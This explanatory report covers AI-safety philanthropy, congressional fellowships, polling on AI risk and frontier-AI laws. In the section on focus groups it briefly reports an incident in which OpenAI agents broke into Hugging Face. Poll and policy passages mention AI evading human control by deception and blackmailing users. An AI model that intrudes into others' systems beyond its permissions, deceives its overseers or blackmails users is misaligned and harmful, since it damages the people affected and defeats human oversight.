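The last figure can't be for AI alone. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed just over $1 billion in 2025 to all its causes, which include global health and farm animals. Coefficient's own AI figures may be too low, because the description of what they cover does not mention policy, so they may leave out grants to think tanks. The large AI grants that its staff highlight are for research: $160 million for a new organisation working on alignment, more than $70 million for the laboratory Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

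The other funders are much smaller. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025. Tallinn is unusually open about wanting restrictions, and the *Bulletin* lists liability laws, speed limits and off-switches among his priorities. Longview Philanthropy directed about $60 million, mostly by advising rich donors. The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017 and is now closing, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had run for less than a year when his exchange collapsed in November 2022 and the fund stopped. At least one AI safety group promised to return the fund's money.

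Some well-known groups have had main donors other than Moskovitz. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, soon after it began. Its largest gift by far came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who donated tokens that the institute valued at about $665 million. Moskovitz's money also reached the institute through several Open Philanthropy grants between 2015 and 2018, but these were tiny compared with Buterin's gift. It is therefore a mistake to attribute the institute's open letters to Moskovitz's money.

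Buterin's cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute also accounts for roughly two-fifths of the best-known estimate of the movement's spending. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who co-wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, has put the money behind "AI existential risk" at $1.6 billion. In a post on X, Weiss-Blatt explained that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out the $665 million from this gift. Adding it raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

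The grant records give a broadly similar total. Coefficient's figures in the table come to about $850 million by the end of 2025, Buterin's gift takes the total past $1.5 billion, and the smaller funders could easily supply the rest. Weiss-Blatt's figure is therefore a reasonable rough count of what donors have committed to the field in a decade or so, though it will soon be too low if Coefficient commits another $1 billion in 2026. But it's a poor measure of political spending, because it includes technical research and counts Buterin's gift in full whether or not the institute has spent it.

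Coefficient Giving's staff think the field needs more money and, above all, more donors. Their *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists give about twenty times as much to climate work as to AI safety and security. It also explains why the source of a grant matters more in policy than in distributing medicine. A conservative group gains from having recognisably conservative funders, and many of Coefficient's best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. A group with several donors can more easily risk annoying one of them. However, the same staff advise more than twenty other donors on AI safety, so a group's various donors may all rely on the same advisers.

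### From a grant to a desk in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is the clearest example of philanthropic money being used to place staff in government. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, is a political scientist who worked briefly as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch CSET. He found that technical experts without political experience were risky to hire, and that few programmes would train them. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Open Philanthropy incubated his fellowship because he had no legal entity of his own, and that it provided almost $3 million for the class of 2022.

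Good Ventures then gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Zwetsloot wanted a wider range of donors, and other supporters have included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. It is hard to tell how far he has succeeded. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists the largest gifts for 2024 as $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, which give out money at the suggestion of donors, and the filings don't have to name those donors.

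Applicants need expertise but no policy experience. Horizon says that it does not screen them for ideology. They could still select themselves by ideology, since effective altruism's own opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "AI safety & policy". But Horizon also recruits elsewhere. For instance, the careers office at Binghamton University, a public university in New York state, circulated *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which describes a new senior level for people with twelve or more years of experience.

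In 2023 the successful applicants took about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policy works and how to write for policymakers. They then approached possible hosts, who chose whether to take them. Opportunity Desk (2026) reports that Horizon makes introductions and helps with interviews, and that nearly every fellow finds a place. Fellows can stay for up to two years. The host directs their work and Horizon pays them. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates earned $70,000. In the next cohort, junior fellows will earn $78,000, senior fellows at least $190,000, and the rest $130,000. A senator can therefore get an AI specialist without using the office's budget, which largely explains why the fellows are so welcome.

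By early 2026, more than 80 Horizon fellows had taken up posts and Horizon was preparing another 35, according to *Senior Program Associate*, a job notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows have worked at the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks ranging from RAND to the conservative Heritage Foundation. By the Washington Examiner's 2025 count, nine had gone to Republican offices in Congress and six to Democratic ones.

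Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review for prospective donors, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. The reviewers thought it was too early to judge how much the fellowship had changed fellows' careers. Some would surely have entered government anyway, but if the fellowship does change careers, a two-year grant can have effects for decades.

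Related programmes support people earlier and later in their careers. Horizon's Career Accelerator offers mentoring, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 per participant, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). GovAI, a research group that began at Oxford with grants from Open Philanthropy, pays fellows $21,000 for three months in Washington. It may also accept government staffers part-time on a proportionate salary, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. That seems more delicate than Horizon's arrangement, because an outside group would be paying someone who already worked for the government.

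### What reporters found in Washington

Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) is the best-known account of the network. Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce Committees.

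Bordelon also reported critics' fear that the network was steering Congress towards distant threats and away from rules that would bind companies immediately. His list of placements is strong evidence of access, and he wrote that the fellows were already involved in negotiations over AI rules. But their involvement does not show that they changed the result. Evidence of influence on a text would be a clause that a fellow proposed and a legislator would otherwise have left out.

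Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation and Horizon were separate. He said the fellowship's organisers had worked as consultants to the foundation only until they could set up their own body and pay the fellows directly. Even The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article, records Levine's denial that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He described fellows who audited AI tools for fairness, studied infrastructure in Africa and helped to run a federal programme of free COVID tests.

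These replies are good evidence against direct control, but they don't fully answer the worry about agreement. A foundation that wants officials to think more about catastrophe doesn't need to instruct anybody if it can pay to train people who already think about it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in his interview with Smith that he hoped the experts whom philanthropists support before governments are ready to regulate could later work for the regulators.

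Bordelon's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (December 2023) complicated his earlier story. It described six other AI fellows, whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had sent to the Senate that autumn. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the funding. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI, had proposed the program over dinner in July and helped find the donors. The companies said they had no part in choosing or placing the fellows.

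Horizon gave this scheme $150,000 of what Zwetsloot called leftover general funds, so the two networks overlapped. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied most on three colleagues for AI legislation. Two of them, Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, had fellows from both networks. Tracing either senator's views to an effective altruist in his office would require ruling out the influence of a colleague paid partly by Microsoft, as well as the senator's own opinions.

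Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, thinks outside funding creates a conflict of interest whenever fellows work on laws that affect their funders. He compared the corporate scheme to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee, and he has made the same complaint about Horizon. Defenders mostly answer that Congress has no better choice. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and its offices often can't afford to hire specialists. Travis Moore founded a rival fellowship, TechCongress, because he once had to ask a technology company to explain a bill to him when he was a congressional aide. He argues that people who understand technology are better at resisting lobbyists.

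Congress lacks AI experts, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* shows that it could fix this quite cheaply. Its old assessment office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a modern equivalent would cost nearer $100 million. The shortage is a good reason to accept outside fellows, but it doesn't make the money behind them neutral. It also suggests that banning such fellowships without replacing them would leave offices more dependent on company briefings.

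In 2025, the Washington Examiner came closer to linking a Horizon fellow to a specific bill. Horizon's profiles described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had supported export controls, and another who had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, had hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for the most advanced chips. The newspaper asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. It also quoted someone close to Horizon who said the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism.

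The sequence of events hints at outside influence, but many national-security hawks want to keep advanced chips from China, and Banks could have reached that view on his own. Successive drafts of the bill, or an aide's recollection of who suggested what, would show whether he did.

The same newspaper found a stronger case in the White House. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held several senior posts there from March 2021 to June 2022. He now runs RAND, which reportedly had a part in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets a university keep paying someone it lends to the government. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on chip exports to China.

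Buchanan, an expert from a think tank that Open Philanthropy had largely financed, did influence policy, but it is less clear whether Open Philanthropy did so through him. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for his pay during his government service. He said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Senator Ted Cruz had claimed in 2024 that such fellows were shaping policy for their organisations' funders, but the newspaper cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them. To show that a funder controlled Buchanan, Cruz would need evidence of an instruction or of a decision that Buchanan made against his own judgement.

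### Rishi Sunak's advisers

The British government's white paper on AI in March 2023 dismissed existential risk as unlikely, though high in impact. Within six months Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced an international summit on AI safety, spoken publicly of existential risk and set up a taskforce, as part of a £100 million commitment.

Two of Sunak's advisers attracted particular attention. Ian Hogarth, who had invested in Anthropic, warned in the Financial Times in April of a race to "God-like AI", and by the summer he was chairing the taskforce. Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit for Sunak, told an effective altruist conference in London in June that anyone who cared about AI safety should consider a government job or secondment. A government spokesperson said that Clifford was not part of the movement's core and denied that the movement was shaping policy.

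Three of four organisations the taskforce took on as partners had received money from donors tied to effective altruism. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team was another partner, had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $3.25 million from Tallinn's fund. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that relied mainly on Tallinn's fund, was arranging to lend its head of AI policy to the science department for one day a week. It had already presented a paper on regulating frontier models to Sunak's special advisers. The paper, which also had authors from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, considered licences for the most powerful models.

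The movement had more access to government in London than in Washington, because people who shared its concerns were running the taskforce and planning the summit. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, saw a deliberate push to place people from such bodies in policy posts, and had told colleagues he had reservations. It is easy to show that officials agreed with the movement, but harder to show who persuaded whom, since Hogarth published his views before he got the job, and Sunak may have picked him because of them.

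The government may instead have changed its mind because of events. In the same months, ChatGPT became famous, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction. Haydn Belfield, a colleague of Kemp's who calls himself an effective altruist, said that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years and had probably not become any better at it: "I just think the world's gotten worse." The summit's focus on frontier AI matched what these groups wanted, but Sunak's government never legislated for licences, which is evidence against the idea that the groups controlled it.

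### Set against the industry's lobbying

AI and technology companies spend heavily on lobbying in Washington. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $6 million combined, according to Transformer. Quartz reported that the watchdog Issue One counted $50 million in lobbying by technology and AI companies in the first nine months of that year. The AI labs' share is growing, but they spend much less than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

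Coefficient's $351 million for AI in 2025 is seven times what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying. Critics are right that the movement is rich, but the two sums cover different activities. Lobbying disclosures include Meta's lobbying on every subject, from taxes to children's safety, and leave out advertising, gifts to think tanks and the $100 million political committees that the industry set up for elections. Most of Coefficient's money went to research and training that involve no contact with legislators. Fellowships are closer to lobbying because they place people in legislators' offices, and the movement looks smaller by that comparison. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, less than half of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025.

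Companies can also buy access without registering it as lobbying. In 2026 a non-profit called the ITI Institute flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung, as Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. Some of the aides worked for co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Several of the hosts were lobbying Congress at the time to override state AI laws. The trip is evidence of access in the same sense as a Horizon placement, although a fellow has months to win an office's trust rather than the afternoon a company gets on a tour.

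The best evidence that the safety groups did not control AI policy is how soon they lost ground. By 2024, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign against strict rules for frontier models, with support from Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Horizon was still placing fellows, but lawmakers who had been alarmed began to hesitate. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, for example, had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier models. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he said that fear was no basis for legislation until someone could tell him which harm the legislation would prevent.

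## How worried is the public, and what made it so?

Most Americans say AI worries them, and in September 2026 most saw at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity. But very few count it among the issues they care about most. Pollsters have measured the worry fairly well, but the evidence about its causes is much weaker.

### How many people fear extinction?

Public First, a London polling firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Together, these groups made up 63 percent of respondents, including 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's. The interviews began the day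 after Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown, in the middle of a week of warnings.

Other pollsters have asked about the same fear and got very different numbers. They include Quinnipiac University Poll, with *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the end of September, and the magazine The Argument, which polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

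| Pollster | Month in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First for Politico | September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| The Argument | May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Events over the summer may explain part of the gap, but the questions also differ. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent can call herself concerned, and might call the risk moderate, without thinking extinction is likely.

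People also tend to give gloomy answers about extinction in general. In April 2023, 44 percent of Americans told the polling firm YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 70 percent said the same of nuclear weapons and 62 percent of an act of God. The 63 percent in the Politico poll is therefore good evidence of unease, but it doesn't mean that most Americans expect AI to kill them.

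### Jobs, children, misinformation and data centres

More ordinary worries are more widespread. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, surveyed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 16 June and 19 July about how AI would affect various parts of life over the next ten years. Sixty-nine percent expected a negative effect on personal privacy, 61 percent on children's safety online, 58 percent on jobs and 51 percent on the accuracy of online news. Of the thirteen subjects Annenberg has asked about this year, only medical research had more optimists than pessimists.

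In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84 percent of Americans were concerned about misinformation and 79 percent about children's development, but 41 percent about a technology ending the human race. When a Quinnipiac University poll made people choose between two dangers to humanity as a whole, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous agents.

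Worry about jobs is rising, and it extends beyond the United States. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent eleven months earlier. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a survey of 37 countries that also found pessimism about jobs and inequality. But people worry more about the labour market than about their own work. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 29 percent feared losing their own job or some of their hours to AI.

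None of this shows much about salience, meaning how far an issue decides people's votes. In The Argument's poll, just 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but didn't put it in their top two. The magazine's headline claim that they "don't care" is too strong, because a voter who can name only two issues may leave out a danger that seems remote or that she doubts any politician can do much about. Still, most of these voters would have been unlikely to vote against a candidate for ignoring AI.

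### Has the worry grown?

Our World in Data warns that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare. The most useful series comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited. That share was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, rose to 52 percent in 2023 and has hardly changed since. Concern has kept rising only among adults under 30.

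In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent by 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. The young again changed most, with the share among those under 30 rising from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026.

Fear of extinction also fell before it rose. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. In November of that year YouGov got 43 percent, and by the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs. Since then it has risen again, mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern among liberals at 61 percent in 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023, while conservatives have stayed at about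 45 percent.

This partisan division seems recent. In data from October 2025, the research group Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Eleven months later, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two surveys asked different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

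### How the question changes the answer

Many of the polls that campaigners cite come from groups that want AI regulated. One of these groups, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026, less than a week before Annenberg's summer survey began. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) had voters choose between no regulation and "regulatory guardrails", which would stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Another question offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful systems.

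| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 68% | 80% | 58% | 8% |
| Guardrails, not "no regulation" (AIPI) | 78% | 82% | 77% | 8% |
| A ban, not "no regulation" (AIPI) | 63% | 73% | 56% | 17% |

Support for guardrails in AIPI's survey was ten points higher than the share who answered "too little" in Annenberg's, probably in large part because AIPI offered no middle answer. In Annenberg's survey, 22 percent chose the middle answer, "about the right amount". The samples also differ, since AIPI used commercial web panels and weighted them to resemble likely voters.

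The wording has a more striking effect on the gap between the parties. Annenberg found that Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points, while AIPI found a difference of 5 points on its guardrails question. Annenberg's question mentioned the government but no particular danger. AIPI's mentioned bioweapons, a danger that hardly anyone in either party wants to ignore. A campaigner for regulation could cite AIPI's result as evidence of bipartisan support, and an opponent could cite Annenberg's as evidence that regulation divides the country.

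Sponsors influence poll results mainly through the questions they choose, and one sponsor can get very different answers from the same people. AIPI's respondents agreed by 84 percent to 7 with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. The statement joined the two claims, so respondents could not agree that Congress should act without also agreeing that the risk was serious. Support for government safety testing was 59 percent when AIPI described the policy and included critics' arguments against it.

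Other advocacy groups have asked questions that themselves suggest danger. Demand Progress asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could soon be dangerous, "for instance" by developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users, and 63 percent said yes. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards", a condition that makes it easy to agree.

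Offering a middle option changes the results just as much in neutral polls. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing AI and continuing, 48 percent chose to pause and 31 percent to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

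Support for some regulation persists across all these wordings. When Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86 percent were in favour.

### Did the warnings cause the worry?

Critics who blame alarmist journalism have to show that coverage was alarming and that it changed readers' minds. Older studies of the news offer them little support. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, 2017) analysed thirty years of New York Times articles and found more optimism than pessimism throughout, although fear of losing control of AI grew towards the end. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60 percent of the 760 British news articles it studied were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. Both studies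 predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the press became alarmist in 2023.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed randomly chosen headlines to 10,800 people and found that those warning of AI catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe. Their main question was whether such warnings distract from AI's present harms. Random assignment makes their experiment much better evidence of cause than any poll. But it doesn't measure how much of the country's worry comes from headlines, because people outside an experiment also read reassuring news, forget what they read and choose what to read.

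In one respect, the polls fit the theory that campaigns created the fear, because concern jumped in 2023, the year of the letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. After six years of tracking, YouGov (2023) recorded a ten-point rise in the share of people in Britain who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, and linked the rise to the statement. But ChatGPT had appeared only a few months before both appeals, and an annual survey can't separate the effect of a new product from the effect of warnings about it.

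Later changes in public opinion fit the theory less well. American concern about extinction from AI fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while Open Philanthropy was expanding its work on AI. Most of its AI funding went to research and training, so the fall doesn't show that campaigns are useless. But it does count against treating the movement's whole budget as spending that raised public fear.

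#### Company heads and rogue agents

In September 2026, only 24 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even so, about half of the respondents to Politico's poll thought that leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups of liberals and conservatives who reacted to scripts arguing for safety rules. In July the script cited the fears of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. This convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. In August the researchers replaced the executives' fears with a real incident, in which OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. They report a "sizable persuasive effect", and many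 participants were horrified.

The comparison suggests that an incident persuades sceptics better than a chief executive does, but it was not a controlled experiment. Engagious gave no effect size and changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. A proper test would show both versions to randomly chosen people at the same time.

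The Hugging Face breach can also explain only so much, because most participants had not heard of it until the researchers told them, weeks after it happened. The biggest recent rise in general pessimism came before the breach. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, 11 points more than in April 2025. At the end of September, after the breach and Amodei's essay, the figure was 53 percent.

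Forlini writes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the Trump administration began attacking "doomerism", and cites the Politico poll. But a single poll can't show growth, and Quinnipiac's figures suggest that at least one kind of pessimism had stopped growing. The administration's attacks also didn't create the party gap over regulation, which Annenberg had already found in the spring.

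#### Experience, and the electricity bill

People's own experience of AI might also explain their worry, but the evidence is contradictory. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But in YouGov's 2023 survey, 63 percent of frequent users worried about extinction, compared with 37 percent of people who never used AI. Both findings are only correlations. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it, and in early 2023 the most frequent users may just have been the people following the debate.

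Tran attributes anxiety about AI to economic insecurity, systems that even their developers can't explain, and a wider loss of trust in institutions. This could help explain why young people have become more negative about AI. According to Gallup, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in a year. But in Annenberg's spring survey, adults under 30 were less worried about their own jobs than people aged 30 to 49, so fear of unemployment can't be the whole explanation. In Clearer Thinking's statistical model, age, sex and similar traits accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in people's concern.

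Data centres provide the best evidence that concrete drawbacks affect public opinion. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. More than nine in ten summer respondents had also answered the spring survey, so a change of sample can't explain the rise. Respondents' views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed, which makes a general panic about AI an unlikely cause.

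Texas Scorecard (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll from March in which the reasons for opposing a local data centre were mostly practical, with 72 percent citing electricity costs and 64 percent water use. In another Politico poll, 37 percent supported a local data centre, but support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 to the monthly energy bill and to 12 percent if it would add $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

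Warnings have probably made some people more afraid of extinction, but nobody has measured how many. They do little to explain the rest of the public's worry, which is mostly about privacy, children, work and bills.

### When does worry become law?

Political scientists have found that even a large majority is often not enough to change policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies with what the government then did. Even when about 80 percent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, found that state policies matched majority opinion only about half the time, and more often on prominent issues.

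On this evidence, 86 percent support for safety standards does not guarantee a federal law, especially while few voters rank AI as a high priority and rich companies oppose strict rules. Legislation on data centres is more likely, because residents can see the cost and know which local officials to blame. Voters trust neither party to handle AI, according to an NBC News poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported, so neither has much of a reputation to defend on the issue.

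Legislators may not need to persuade voters that AI could kill them to win support for AI laws. In the first round of Engagious' focus groups, people supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives in both rounds disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to particular rules. The proposals in the focus group script included incident reports, government tests and a compulsory "kill switch".

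A crisis could also make AI salient very quickly. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI to abortion. He says polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it.

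## Which parts of AI laws come from fear of catastrophe?

Fear of catastrophe has produced AI laws that apply only to developers of very large models and make them plan for disasters that have never happened. Six measures since 2023 fit this description, wholly or in part. President Trump revoked one and Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed another. The remaining four cover harms far smaller than extinction, and the American ones mostly require companies to publish their plans and report serious accidents.

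All six measures define the models they cover by a compute threshold, an amount of arithmetic used in training. Most set it at 10²⁶ operations. A developer knows roughly how much computing the training will take, so it can tell whether the law will apply before there is a model to test. The threshold is much less useful for judging danger, because some models are more capable despite using less computing.

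| Measure | Threshold | Harm it covers | Main duties | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 |
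| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk (2024) | 10²⁵ operations, though regulators can add other models | Large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with these duties applying since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Safety plan, shutdown capability, audits, no release if the risk is unreasonable | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
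| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Much as SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
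| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Much as New York, plus whistleblower protection and yearly audits | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### The White House's number

President Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it concerned discrimination, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI, but one section dealt with "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of what such a model might do, which were to carry out powerful cyberattacks, evade human control by deception, or help amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies training these models had to tell the government about their plans, their test results and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers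 set during training, which a thief could use to run the model.

Bordelon reported in Politico in December 2023 that the think tank RAND had played a key part in drafting the order, including the reporting requirements. He cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

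This is evidence that RAND influenced the text, but not that Open Philanthropy controlled it. RAND has advised the American military since the 1940s, so it had reason to worry about weapons without a donor's prompting.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but some of its wording survived in California. SB 1047, whose final text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a computing cluster using the order's figures of more than 100 gigabits per second for network speed and at least 10²⁰ operations per second for capacity. It also used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", and the same phrase is now in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Bordelon's account is right, RAND helped set the number that determines which companies these three states regulate, though not what those companies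 have to do.

### Brussels and systemic risk

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, regulated AI mostly by its use, with strict rules for systems that sort job applicants or help the police. General-purpose models have no single use, so the draft largely did not cover them. The Future of Life Institute lobbied in Brussels from 2021 to have the law cover them.

In April 2023 Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics researchers publicly asked for the same change as the institute, mainly because of harms the models were already causing. ChatGPT had come out while the European Parliament was still working on its version of the law, and a law on AI that ignored chatbots would have been hard to defend. Late that year France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with self-regulation, but failed. The institute got much of what it wanted, but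 because so many others wanted the same thing, nobody can say how much it influenced the result.

The final act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. The broad definition covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely because so many other products depend on the model. A model could qualify by discriminating on a huge scale or by helping to make a weapon.

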